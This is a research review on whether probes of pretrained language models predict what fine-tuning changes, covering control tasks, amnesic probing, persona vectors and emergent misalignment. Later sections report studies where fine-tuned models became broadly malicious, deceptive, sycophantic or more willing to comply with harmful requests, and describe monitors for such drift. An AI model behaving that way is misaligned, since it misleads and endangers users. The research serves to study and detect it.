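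The gap to full fine-tuning is just as hard to interpret. Griffiths and Musolesi compared each layer before and after fine-tuning with centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. In the deepest layers, the similarity dropped to between 0.25 and 0.49. Fine-tuning changed these layers substantially, so the extra accuracy could reflect new learning as well as information the output layer had not used.

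They also probed existing pretrained models layer by layer. Probes read semantic roles best at 92% of the depth of GPT-2 Small, 71% of the depth of GPT-2 Medium, and only 17% of the depth of the smallest Pythia model. A probe at a fixed relative depth would therefore underestimate how well some of these models represent semantic roles.

### What a low score means

A low score is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent. The concept may be in another layer, spread over several tokens, or present in a form that no linear probe can detect. A researcher can easily check the first two possibilities by probing every layer and letting the probe weight the tokens. A nonlinear probe can check the third, but it may learn the task itself rather than detect what the model already represents, so the researcher should compare its score with the same probe's score on a randomly initialised model.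 Because the scores are meant as a forecast, the researcher should choose the probes before fine-tuning.

If all these probes fail, the concept is more likely to be absent from the base model. Fine-tuning may still succeed with enough labels, as training on ImageNet without pretraining did. A model that lacks the concept should need more training data, but its accuracy after training on a large dataset cannot show whether it did.

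### Predicting accuracy from several probes

A combination of probe scores might predict accuracy better than a single score. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tested this on 25 language models in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*. Their seven probing tasks covered linguistic properties such as verb tense, whether the subject is singular, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. Each model had 12 layers, so the seven tasks gave 84 scores per model. They used linear regression to predict each model's accuracy after fine-tuning on six tasks from GLUE, a standard language benchmark. These tasks included judging sentiment, paraphrase and entailment.

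The regression on the best three probe scores for each task had a root mean square prediction error 42% to 81% lower than the same regression on random numbers. Each score came from the most accurate of seven types of classifier, not all of them linear, but logistic regression alone did nearly as well. Probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours, compared with about 30 GPU hours for fine-tuning. This saves compute only once enough fine-tuned models exist to fit the regression.

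The main weakness is overfitting. There are 95,284 ways to choose three scores from 84, and Zhu and colleagues selected the combination with the lowest cross-validated error on only 25 data points, then reported that same error. A fairer baseline would pick the best of as many random combinations. The selected scores were also unstable. When Zhu and colleagues trained each probe on a third as many examples, the average error reduction hardly changed, but only 2 of the 18 selected scores stayed the same.

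The 25 models are also not independent. Zhu and colleagues made twenty of them by copying four originals and damaging the copies with further training on scrambled text. The damage probably lowers both probe scores and fine-tuned accuracy, which would make one predict the other. On a task about duplicate questions, RoBERTa and its copies scored above 90% and most other models about 80%, so any scores that separate the RoBERTa models from the rest would predict accuracy well.

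Zhu and colleagues checked for this by trying to identify which original model each copy came from, using three probe scores. The best accuracy was 8%, which they take as evidence that the copies are sufficiently distinct. But always guessing RoBERTa would be right 24% of the time, so the 8% is hard to interpret.

Even if probe scores reliably predicted fine-tuned accuracy, they would not show which concepts fine-tuning amplifies. One of the three best predictors of accuracy at classifying film reviews by sentiment was how well a probe could read from the first layer whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Learning to classify reviews is unlikely to amplify that distinction. The score more probably reflects the general quality of the model, since better models tend to do better at most tasks. Comparing concepts within one model, as Mehri and Schütze do with relations, rules out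 general quality as an explanation. Accuracy also does not show whether the model amplified an existing direction or learned a new one.

### Predicting which features will change

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to forecasting what fine-tuning changes inside a model. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable concept.

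To predict which features fine-tuning will change, they run the original model on problems from the fine-tuning data, with and without two solved examples in the prompt, and select the 100 features whose activations change most. Their transferability score for another subject, such as law or engineering, measures either how active these features are on its questions or how much their activations change when the prompt includes solved examples from that subject.

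Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems. Of the 100 features they predicted, 57 were among the 100 that changed most. Two random sets of 100 from the SAE's 28,672 features would usually share none. A harder baseline to beat would be the 100 features most active on mathematical text, since these have the most room to change.

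Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on a separate mathematics test from 74.7% to 81.3% but lowered its score in most subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. Engineering fell by 9.8% and law by 0.2%. Across three models, the version of the score that uses solved examples had correlations of 0.77 to 0.81 with the size of these changes, while the version that uses activity alone ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. A probe trained to predict the changes directly from activations had a correlation of 0.03, or 0.08 when trained on SAE features instead. But MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, which is very little data for fitting a probe.

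The correlations probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Zhang and colleagues calculated them on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. Selecting subjects this way tends to inflate a correlation, and nobody could do it before fine-tuning. The score also predicts how much performance will change, but not whether it will rise or fall. When they trained the model by reinforcement learning instead, the correlation was low because the method identified fewer of the features that changed. Using the features that had actually changed restored a strong correlation, but finding them requires the trained model.

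All three models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the results may not carry over to base models. The method also ranks features by the squared change in their activation, which treats strengthening and weakening alike. A feature could therefore be among the 57 correct predictions because fine-tuning suppressed it.

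## Concepts a probe can read but the model does not use

A high probe score can also mislead a forecaster. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task in which the tense of a sentence could not help. Probes still read the tense from the trained networks about 80% of the time.

### Tense in a task where it cannot help

Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. They made tense irrelevant to the task by keeping only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built two similar datasets, one in which every subject was singular and one in which every object was. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on equally many pairs from the full dataset, where these properties varied. They then froze each network and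 trained a probe for the property on separate sentences that included both of its values.

The table gives the results for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Probe accuracy when the property varied in training | Probe accuracy when it was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

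Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained GloVe vectors that the networks started with, and training on the task mostly left it in place. In networks trained on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. The filtering was imperfect, since its rules agreed with standard tense labels only 89% of the time, but a few stray present-tense sentences are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

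Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task in which a network classified whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. In smaller networks the probe did worse while accuracy on the task stayed the same, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information the task does not require.

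These results do not refute the forecast, which covers only fine-tuning that depends on the concept. But the probe cannot tell a forecaster whether the fine-tuning task does. (The probes also had a hidden layer, so the results show that the information was present but not that it was linear.)

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also score well because it has learned the property from its own training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this risk with a control task. If the real task is to label parts of speech, "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run". In the control task, each word gets one random label and keeps it everywhere, so "run" might always be labelled an adjective. Grammatical information in the activations doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise the label of each word.

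selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang applied several probes to ELMo, an early pretrained language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes are nearly equally accurate, but the large nonlinear one can memorise almost anything. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher there (31.4).

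*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can solve a control task. The random labels depend only on the word, which the activations identify, so high control accuracy may partly reflect the representation. The control must also preserve any shortcut the probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for whether a state taken from the model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves this shortcut, and all 50 main probes beat that control.

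Even perfect selectivity would not show that the model uses a concept. Ravichander and colleagues ruled out memorised words by putting different verbs and nouns in the probe's training and test sets, but the information the probe read was still irrelevant to the task.

### Removing a property from BERT

Amnesic probing tests for use by deleting a property and checking whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's activations, then remove the classifier's direction w from every activation:

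h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w

The new activation has no component along w, so this classifier can no longer tell the classes apart. Another classifier may still detect the property along a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues train a new one on h′, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They then have BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

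BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%, because the words it had to predict were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
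| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a decodable property that the model does not use. A probe could identify them well above the baseline, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance, based on a rank correlation of about 0.09 in size (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because with six properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not be significant. The result also depends on using raw accuracy. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy but beats its baseline by only 7 points. Ranking the properties by their margin over the baseline instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word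 accuracy. That figure is no more reliable, because properties with many labels have low baselines and the procedure also removes more directions for them. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random did nearly as much damage.

Whether BERT uses a property also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word BERT had to predict, as in pretraining, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT can use information in one setting that it does not use in another.

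### How a probe comes to read a correlated concept

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe may rely on a correlated concept even when the intended one would give perfect accuracy. The paper's example uses two features, gender and profession.

| Label for gender | Gender feature | Profession feature |
|---|---|---|
| + | 1 | 1 |
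| + | 3 | −1 |
| − | −1 | −1 |
| − | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the gender feature gives the correct label every time. But logistic regression trained for long enough on separable data approaches the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest points. A probe with weights (1,0) uses only gender and has a margin of 1. Weights of (1,1) also classify every point correctly, with a margin of √2, or about 1.41. The trained probe therefore weights profession as heavily as gender and points 45° away from the gender axis. Profession helps because it agrees with gender on the hardest points, where the gender feature is only ±1. The probe gets the gender wrong for a new person with features (1,−2).

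A difference of means would avoid the problem in this example because profession averages to zero in both classes, but it would tilt towards profession if the first and third rows were more common than the others.

The tilt can also make amnesic probing falsely indicate that a model uses a concept. Suppose a model uses only profession, and we remove the probe's direction (1,1) from its activations. The profession feature m becomes (m − g)/2, where g is the gender feature. This is zero for the first and third rows, so the model can no longer distinguish the professions. Its accuracy falls even though it never used gender.

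Kumar, Tan and Sharma found the same failure in RoBERTa. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so it could not help predict the label, and then applied Elazar and colleagues' removal method. On an entailment task, accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data given to the removal method. This criticism weakens the positive findings about BERT more than the finding about phrase boundaries, because removing too much information would lower performance, and removing phrase boundaries did not. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that two newer methods remove a property with less damage to other information.

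### Debiasing that makes a bias easier to read

In the cases so far, a property stayed decodable although the model did not use it. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found a property that became more decodable as the model made fewer errors from relying on it. They fine-tuned BERT to judge entailment, a task where models tend to follow the word-overlap rule behind McCoy and colleagues' example of the lawyer and the judge. Debiasing methods counter this by training a weak model that learns the shortcut, then training the main model with less weight on the examples that the weak model classifies well.

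Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear probe to detect the word overlap itself. They report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the probe's labels without a classifier divided by the number needed with one. Higher compression means the overlap is easier to extract. The last column gives accuracy on pairs with full overlap but no entailment.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
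|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | not tested |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | 77.4% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned with debiasing | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

The debiased row shows one of eight debiased models. All eight had higher compression and better accuracy than the ordinary fine-tuned model. Compression also rose with each increase in the strength of one debiasing method. It correlated positively with robustness in six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias. The exception was negative words such as "not" in the same entailment dataset. In a second dataset, two debiased models improved on the misleading pairs while their compression fell.

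The debiased models may still use overlap. The misleading pairs all have the answer "not entailed", so a model could do well on them by detecting overlap and answering "entailment" less often when it is present. Detecting overlap more sharply would help such a model. Either way, a forecaster could not have inferred the effect on the answers from the growth in separation. Mendelson and Belinkov did not compare directions either, so the growth could be amplification or a new component.

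### Tests in current language models

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

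Removing 16 features shared by the two rankings changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The comparison favours the shared features because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the answer. It still shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which parts of the activation matter, even for a concept that affects behaviour.

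Other recent experiments give mixed results. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer found the correct answer on 74% of the trials the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), by contrast, reports that adding a decodable direction for the language of a text reliably changed the language in which several models wrote.

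A model may use a concept even when steering with it fails. In medical language models, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering on the same case (r = −0.002). But erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, apparently because most of its signal overlapped with information the models needed for the task.

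### Idle information that fine-tuning puts to use

Most of this evidence concerns what a model uses now, but the forecast is about what it will use after further training. A base model may start using a concept only when fine-tuning rewards it for doing so. Ravichander and colleagues suggest studying whether models learn to use encoded information in later tasks. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that probing should aim to measure how much a representation helps a later learner. On that view, the probe stands in for the learner, so it doesn't matter whether the original model used the information.

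*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives an example involving negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In six base models, a linear probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but four of the models answered poorly when asked directly. All four improved after post-training. The table gives AUC, converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores, for the two of these models with checkpoints from each stage.

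| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The probe scores remained perfect after fine-tuning. An amnesic test on the base models might have led researchers to conclude that the information was unused, and the test would have poorly predicted the effect of fine-tuning.

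Laubrock had no comparable statements whose truth the probes read poorly, so the result does not show that the probe's score predicted the improvement. Fine-tuning also sometimes changed the representation itself, not only how the model used it. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned OLMo 2's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12, the base model gained 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, a similar transfer gave at most 23%, and most of the change appeared at the tokens after the statement.

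The training data probably determined which information the models began to use. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none asking whether a person or an AI had written a text. Post-training made the six models' answers to that second question worse on average, although probes could read the authorship well.

### When the objection still holds

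The reply fails if the probe has read a correlated concept. Laubrock also trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones. In the two base models above, its AUC was 0.18 and 0.16, so it usually ranked the false statements as truer. It had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when there is no negation, so a forecast based on this probe would not have been about truth.

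Fine-tuning can lead to the same error as probing. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news texts labelled as human or AI writing. A control run used the same texts with random labels.

| Texts in the test | AUC of answers, random labels | AUC of answers, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Local newspaper articles | 0.48 | 0.94 |
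| Textbook summaries | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Students' chat messages | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The model used the information, as the reply predicts, and what it learned carried over to two other kinds of text. On the chats, its answers were worse than chance and followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model. The features that mark AI writing evidently differ between news and casual messages. Running the news probe on chats before fine-tuning could have revealed this risk, which testing it on more news could not have done.

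*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, includes this kind of check in its definition of strong decodability. The probe must still give the right answer, without retraining, when the researcher changes the instruction so that the usual cue no longer indicates the concept. For a probe that detects harmful requests, this test would use harmless requests containing the same trigger words as harmful ones. Kumar, Tan and Sharma offer a way to train a cleaner probe, using only examples in which the correlated label has a single value.

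A probe can also read exactly the intended concept and still give a false positive, if the fine-tuning data contain an easier feature that predicts the same labels. Models relied on spurious features in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, and on surface rules in Warstadt and colleagues', even though they were able to learn the intended features. Refining the probe for the target concept cannot reveal the easier feature. The forecaster has to probe for that feature as well, and count how many training examples contradict it.

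## Character traits followed from pretraining through post-training

Pretraining text includes villains' and flatterers' speech as well as helpful answers, so a base model can continue a text as any of these characters. Post-training then makes some of these characters more likely than others. Traits are a demanding test of the forecast because post-training can weaken a trait as easily as strengthen it.

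Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and into its post-trained versions. The traits were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor.

### Extracting a trait from a base model

The directions they followed are persona vectors, introduced in *Persona Vectors* by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025). A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that show its opposite. Extracting one requires only a plain-language description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Chen's team used instruction-tuned models, which take on a trait when instructed to in a system prompt (text placed before the conversation).

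Base models do not follow system prompts reliably, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues give them text to continue. One description says that a character called Alex is intent on causing harm, and its counterpart says that he is ethical and kind. The model then continues a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Each trait has five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations. A second language model scores every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only those that score above 50 on both. They average the activations over the generated words at one layer, and the difference of means is the persona vector v.

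For steering, they rescale v to suit the model it is added to:

h ← h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

Here μ is the average length of an activation at that layer in the model being steered. The usual setting, c = 0.5, adds a vector half as long as a typical activation, which is a strong push. Activations change greatly in length during pretraining, so scaling by μ makes checkpoints comparable. The steering effect is the average trait score with steering minus the average without it, on 20 new situations that do not mention the trait.

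### How early the directions appear

After 4 and 8 billion tokens of pretraining, the model's text was too incoherent, or showed too little of the traits, to give any direction. After about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining, steering raised the evil score by 9.7 points, the sycophancy score by 12.1 and the impoliteness score by 16.9. Neither random directions of the same length nor directions computed from the same continuations with shuffled labels had this effect.

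The method found a humour direction later than it did for the other three traits, at 21 billion tokens, and the effect stayed below 9 points in every base checkpoint. The 0.22% figure therefore applies only to those three. The method needs coherent text, so the directions may exist before it can detect them.

The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the directions from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, but it means only about 9% (0.3²) of an early direction's squared length lies along the final one.

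Successful steering does not show that two directions are the same. In the final base model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted directions for evil from dialogues and from short stories, which gave them three in total. The cosines between them were all below 0.5, yet each direction raised the evil score on average across the three kinds of prompt. The model evidently has several distinct directions that make its text more evil.

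### Base directions in the post-trained model

The next table shows how far directions from three points in pretraining moved the scores of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the fully post-trained model.

| Trait | Earliest direction | Direction from halfway | Final base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.1 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | 4.7 | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | 0.8 (not significant) | 6.3 | 9.6 |
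| Humorous | 0.2 (not significant) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that even very early directions still steer the post-trained model. Their results support this for sycophancy. For evil, the earliest effect is statistically significant but only a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, and no impolite direction had a significant effect until about halfway through pretraining. The evidence is much stronger for the final base directions, all four of which had a significant effect, although the one for humour was small.

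### What each stage of post-training changed

OLMo-3's developers post-trained it in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted new directions after each stage and steered each resulting model with the directions extracted from it.

| Trait | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
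|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning increased three of the effects and almost eliminated the fourth, probably because the example answers were polite. DPO partly reversed all four changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the falls in evil and sycophancy during DPO to preference data that penalised harmful content. They suspect that the effects rose during supervised fine-tuning mostly because directions are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions.

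Steering every model with the final base direction avoids that problem, and it gives a different picture of impoliteness.

| Trait | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Humorous | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The base model's impolite direction worked well in the supervised fine-tuned model, while that model's own impolite direction had almost no effect. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different layers and strengths for this trait, but it suggests that supervised fine-tuning left the base direction usable and mainly made impoliteness harder to elicit and extract. The effect of every base direction fell after supervised fine-tuning, mostly during DPO.

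These numbers measure how strongly a model responds to steering, not how often it shows the trait unprompted. A model that is never rude by default may still become rude easily when steered. Even so, the presence of a direction in the base model was not enough to predict whether post-training would amplify its effect. All four directions were present in the base model, but by the end of post-training the effect of the models' own directions had risen for three traits and fallen by almost half for impoliteness. The strength of the effect in the base model would not have predicted this either, because impoliteness had the largest effect there.

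The experiment gave broadly similar results on Apertus-8B, another open model, whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Directions from the final base checkpoint moved the post-trained model's scores by 29.8 points for sycophancy and 28.7 for impoliteness, but by only 4.5 for evil. The evil direction had moved the base model's score by 32.0 points, although with stronger steering. Evil seems to have lost the most effect in Apertus-8B, whereas impoliteness lost the most in OLMo-3.

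### Reading the sign from the training data

A forecast of whether a trait will rise or fall must account for the training data. Runjin Chen's team proposed measuring how the training data project onto the trait direction. The projection can be positive or negative, so it can indicate which way the trait will shift, which the trait's presence alone does not show. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, describe the persona-vector work as a way to monitor, predict and reduce the shifts that fine-tuning causes. The persona-vector work takes its directions from instruction-tuned models, so it does not test a forecast from the base model.

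*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes its forecast from the training data, without first choosing a trait direction. The method runs the untuned model on the training examples and averages its activations at the last token to get a vector for each layer. It then steers the untuned model with these vectors, at a strength α, while the model answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" If the answers shift towards pandas, the method forecasts that training on the data will cause the same shift. The datasets came from earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that appear unrelated to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, in percent.

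| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After the biased data | After ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 13.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 9.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

The method predicted the direction of change correctly in three cases, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. It predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, but the preference fell. Training on ordinary data almost eliminated that preference too, so the bias in the data did not cause most of the fall. The preference was slightly higher after training on the biased data than after training on ordinary data, as the method predicted. The results make the method look better than it is, because the experimenters tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best.

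Preferences that start high may be especially prone to such swings. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a model on data with no intended preference and tracked how likely it was to name each of several animals. The higher an animal's initial probability, the more that probability fluctuated during training, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. Initial probability predicted the size of the changes but not their direction, as some probabilities rose and others fell. Part of the correlation is probably arithmetic, since a probability close to zero has little room to fall.

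For *Alignment Forecasting*, a much larger comparison, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 failings, such as deception and sycophancy. The data again seemed important, as the choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the model or the failing did. Their best forecaster combined a language model's assessment of the dataset with how often each failing had emerged in other runs and how often the untuned model already chose the bad answer. It reached an AUC of 0.80 on new datasets and stronger models, while leading language models asked to predict the outcome directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The untuned model's tendency was only a weak signal, but it was measured from multiple-choice answers, and a probe might have detected more.

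The side effects of training a trait also depend on the training method. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry et al., 2026) trained models towards one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 others. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those of the same training on other models, but only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning on the same model. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, supervised training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

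### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave broadly. This effect, called emergent misalignment, provides the clearest cases of training data bringing out an unwanted trait. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

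In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment among features that might predate fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they thought the relevant concepts probably form during pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, which also made it broadly misaligned. They selected the 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features whose activation had risen most, and steered the original model with each.

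Ten of these features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Steering towards it made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that a toxic character makes the wrong answers more likely, so strengthening that character is an easy way to reduce the training loss, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

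Both the feature's activation and the model's behavior depended on the data. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although tests found no misaligned answers at that level. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Only 35 more training steps on correct code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same number on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

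This is good evidence that fine-tuning can amplify a feature the model already has, but it is not a forecast, because the researchers found the feature by looking for what had grown during fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied a similar method to four open-weight models. They found that the same fine-tuning amplified features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation and suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

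Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, chose the directions before fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one, and took the main differences between the activations as a small set of directions. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activations throughout training. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

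In this experiment, directions that existed before fine-tuning were needed for the broad trait to form. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the broad trait may have failed to form because the model hadn't learned the advice. Removing them after ordinary fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other directions may also contribute. The directions came from an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment does not show that pretraining produced them.

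Directions fixed in advance can also track a change once training is under way. Nghiem and colleagues took seven trait directions, including honesty and power-seeking, from four instruction-tuned models and measured the drift along each during fine-tuning:

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d

where h̄₀ is the average activation before training, h̄ₖ the average at checkpoint k, and d the trait direction. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On three datasets that they had not used for calibration, their monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. In Llama and Gemma models, harmless mathematics data and bad medical advice caused drift in almost the same direction, and only the distance distinguished them. A forecaster who knew only which way the model would move could not have told those two datasets apart.

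### Predicting which questions go wrong

Emergent misalignment affects a model's replies to some prompts much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on insecure code. The average harmlessness of its replies to "I feel bored" fell from 100 to 83, while the average for a question about a dinner party stayed at 99. They tested whether the model's state before this fine-tuning could predict such differences.

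The pretrained model's behaviour was a weak guide. Across the questions, its harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with those of the fine-tuned models, which corresponds to 9% of the variation. Activations did better. For each question's activation aᵢ, the researchers computed 150 numbers,

xᵢⱼ = (aᵢ·dⱼ)²

where each dⱼ is a random direction. They then used lasso, a form of linear regression that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero, to predict the scores after fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the predictions explained between about 20% and 50% of the variation. Activations from the pretrained model did about as well as activations from the instruction-tuned model.

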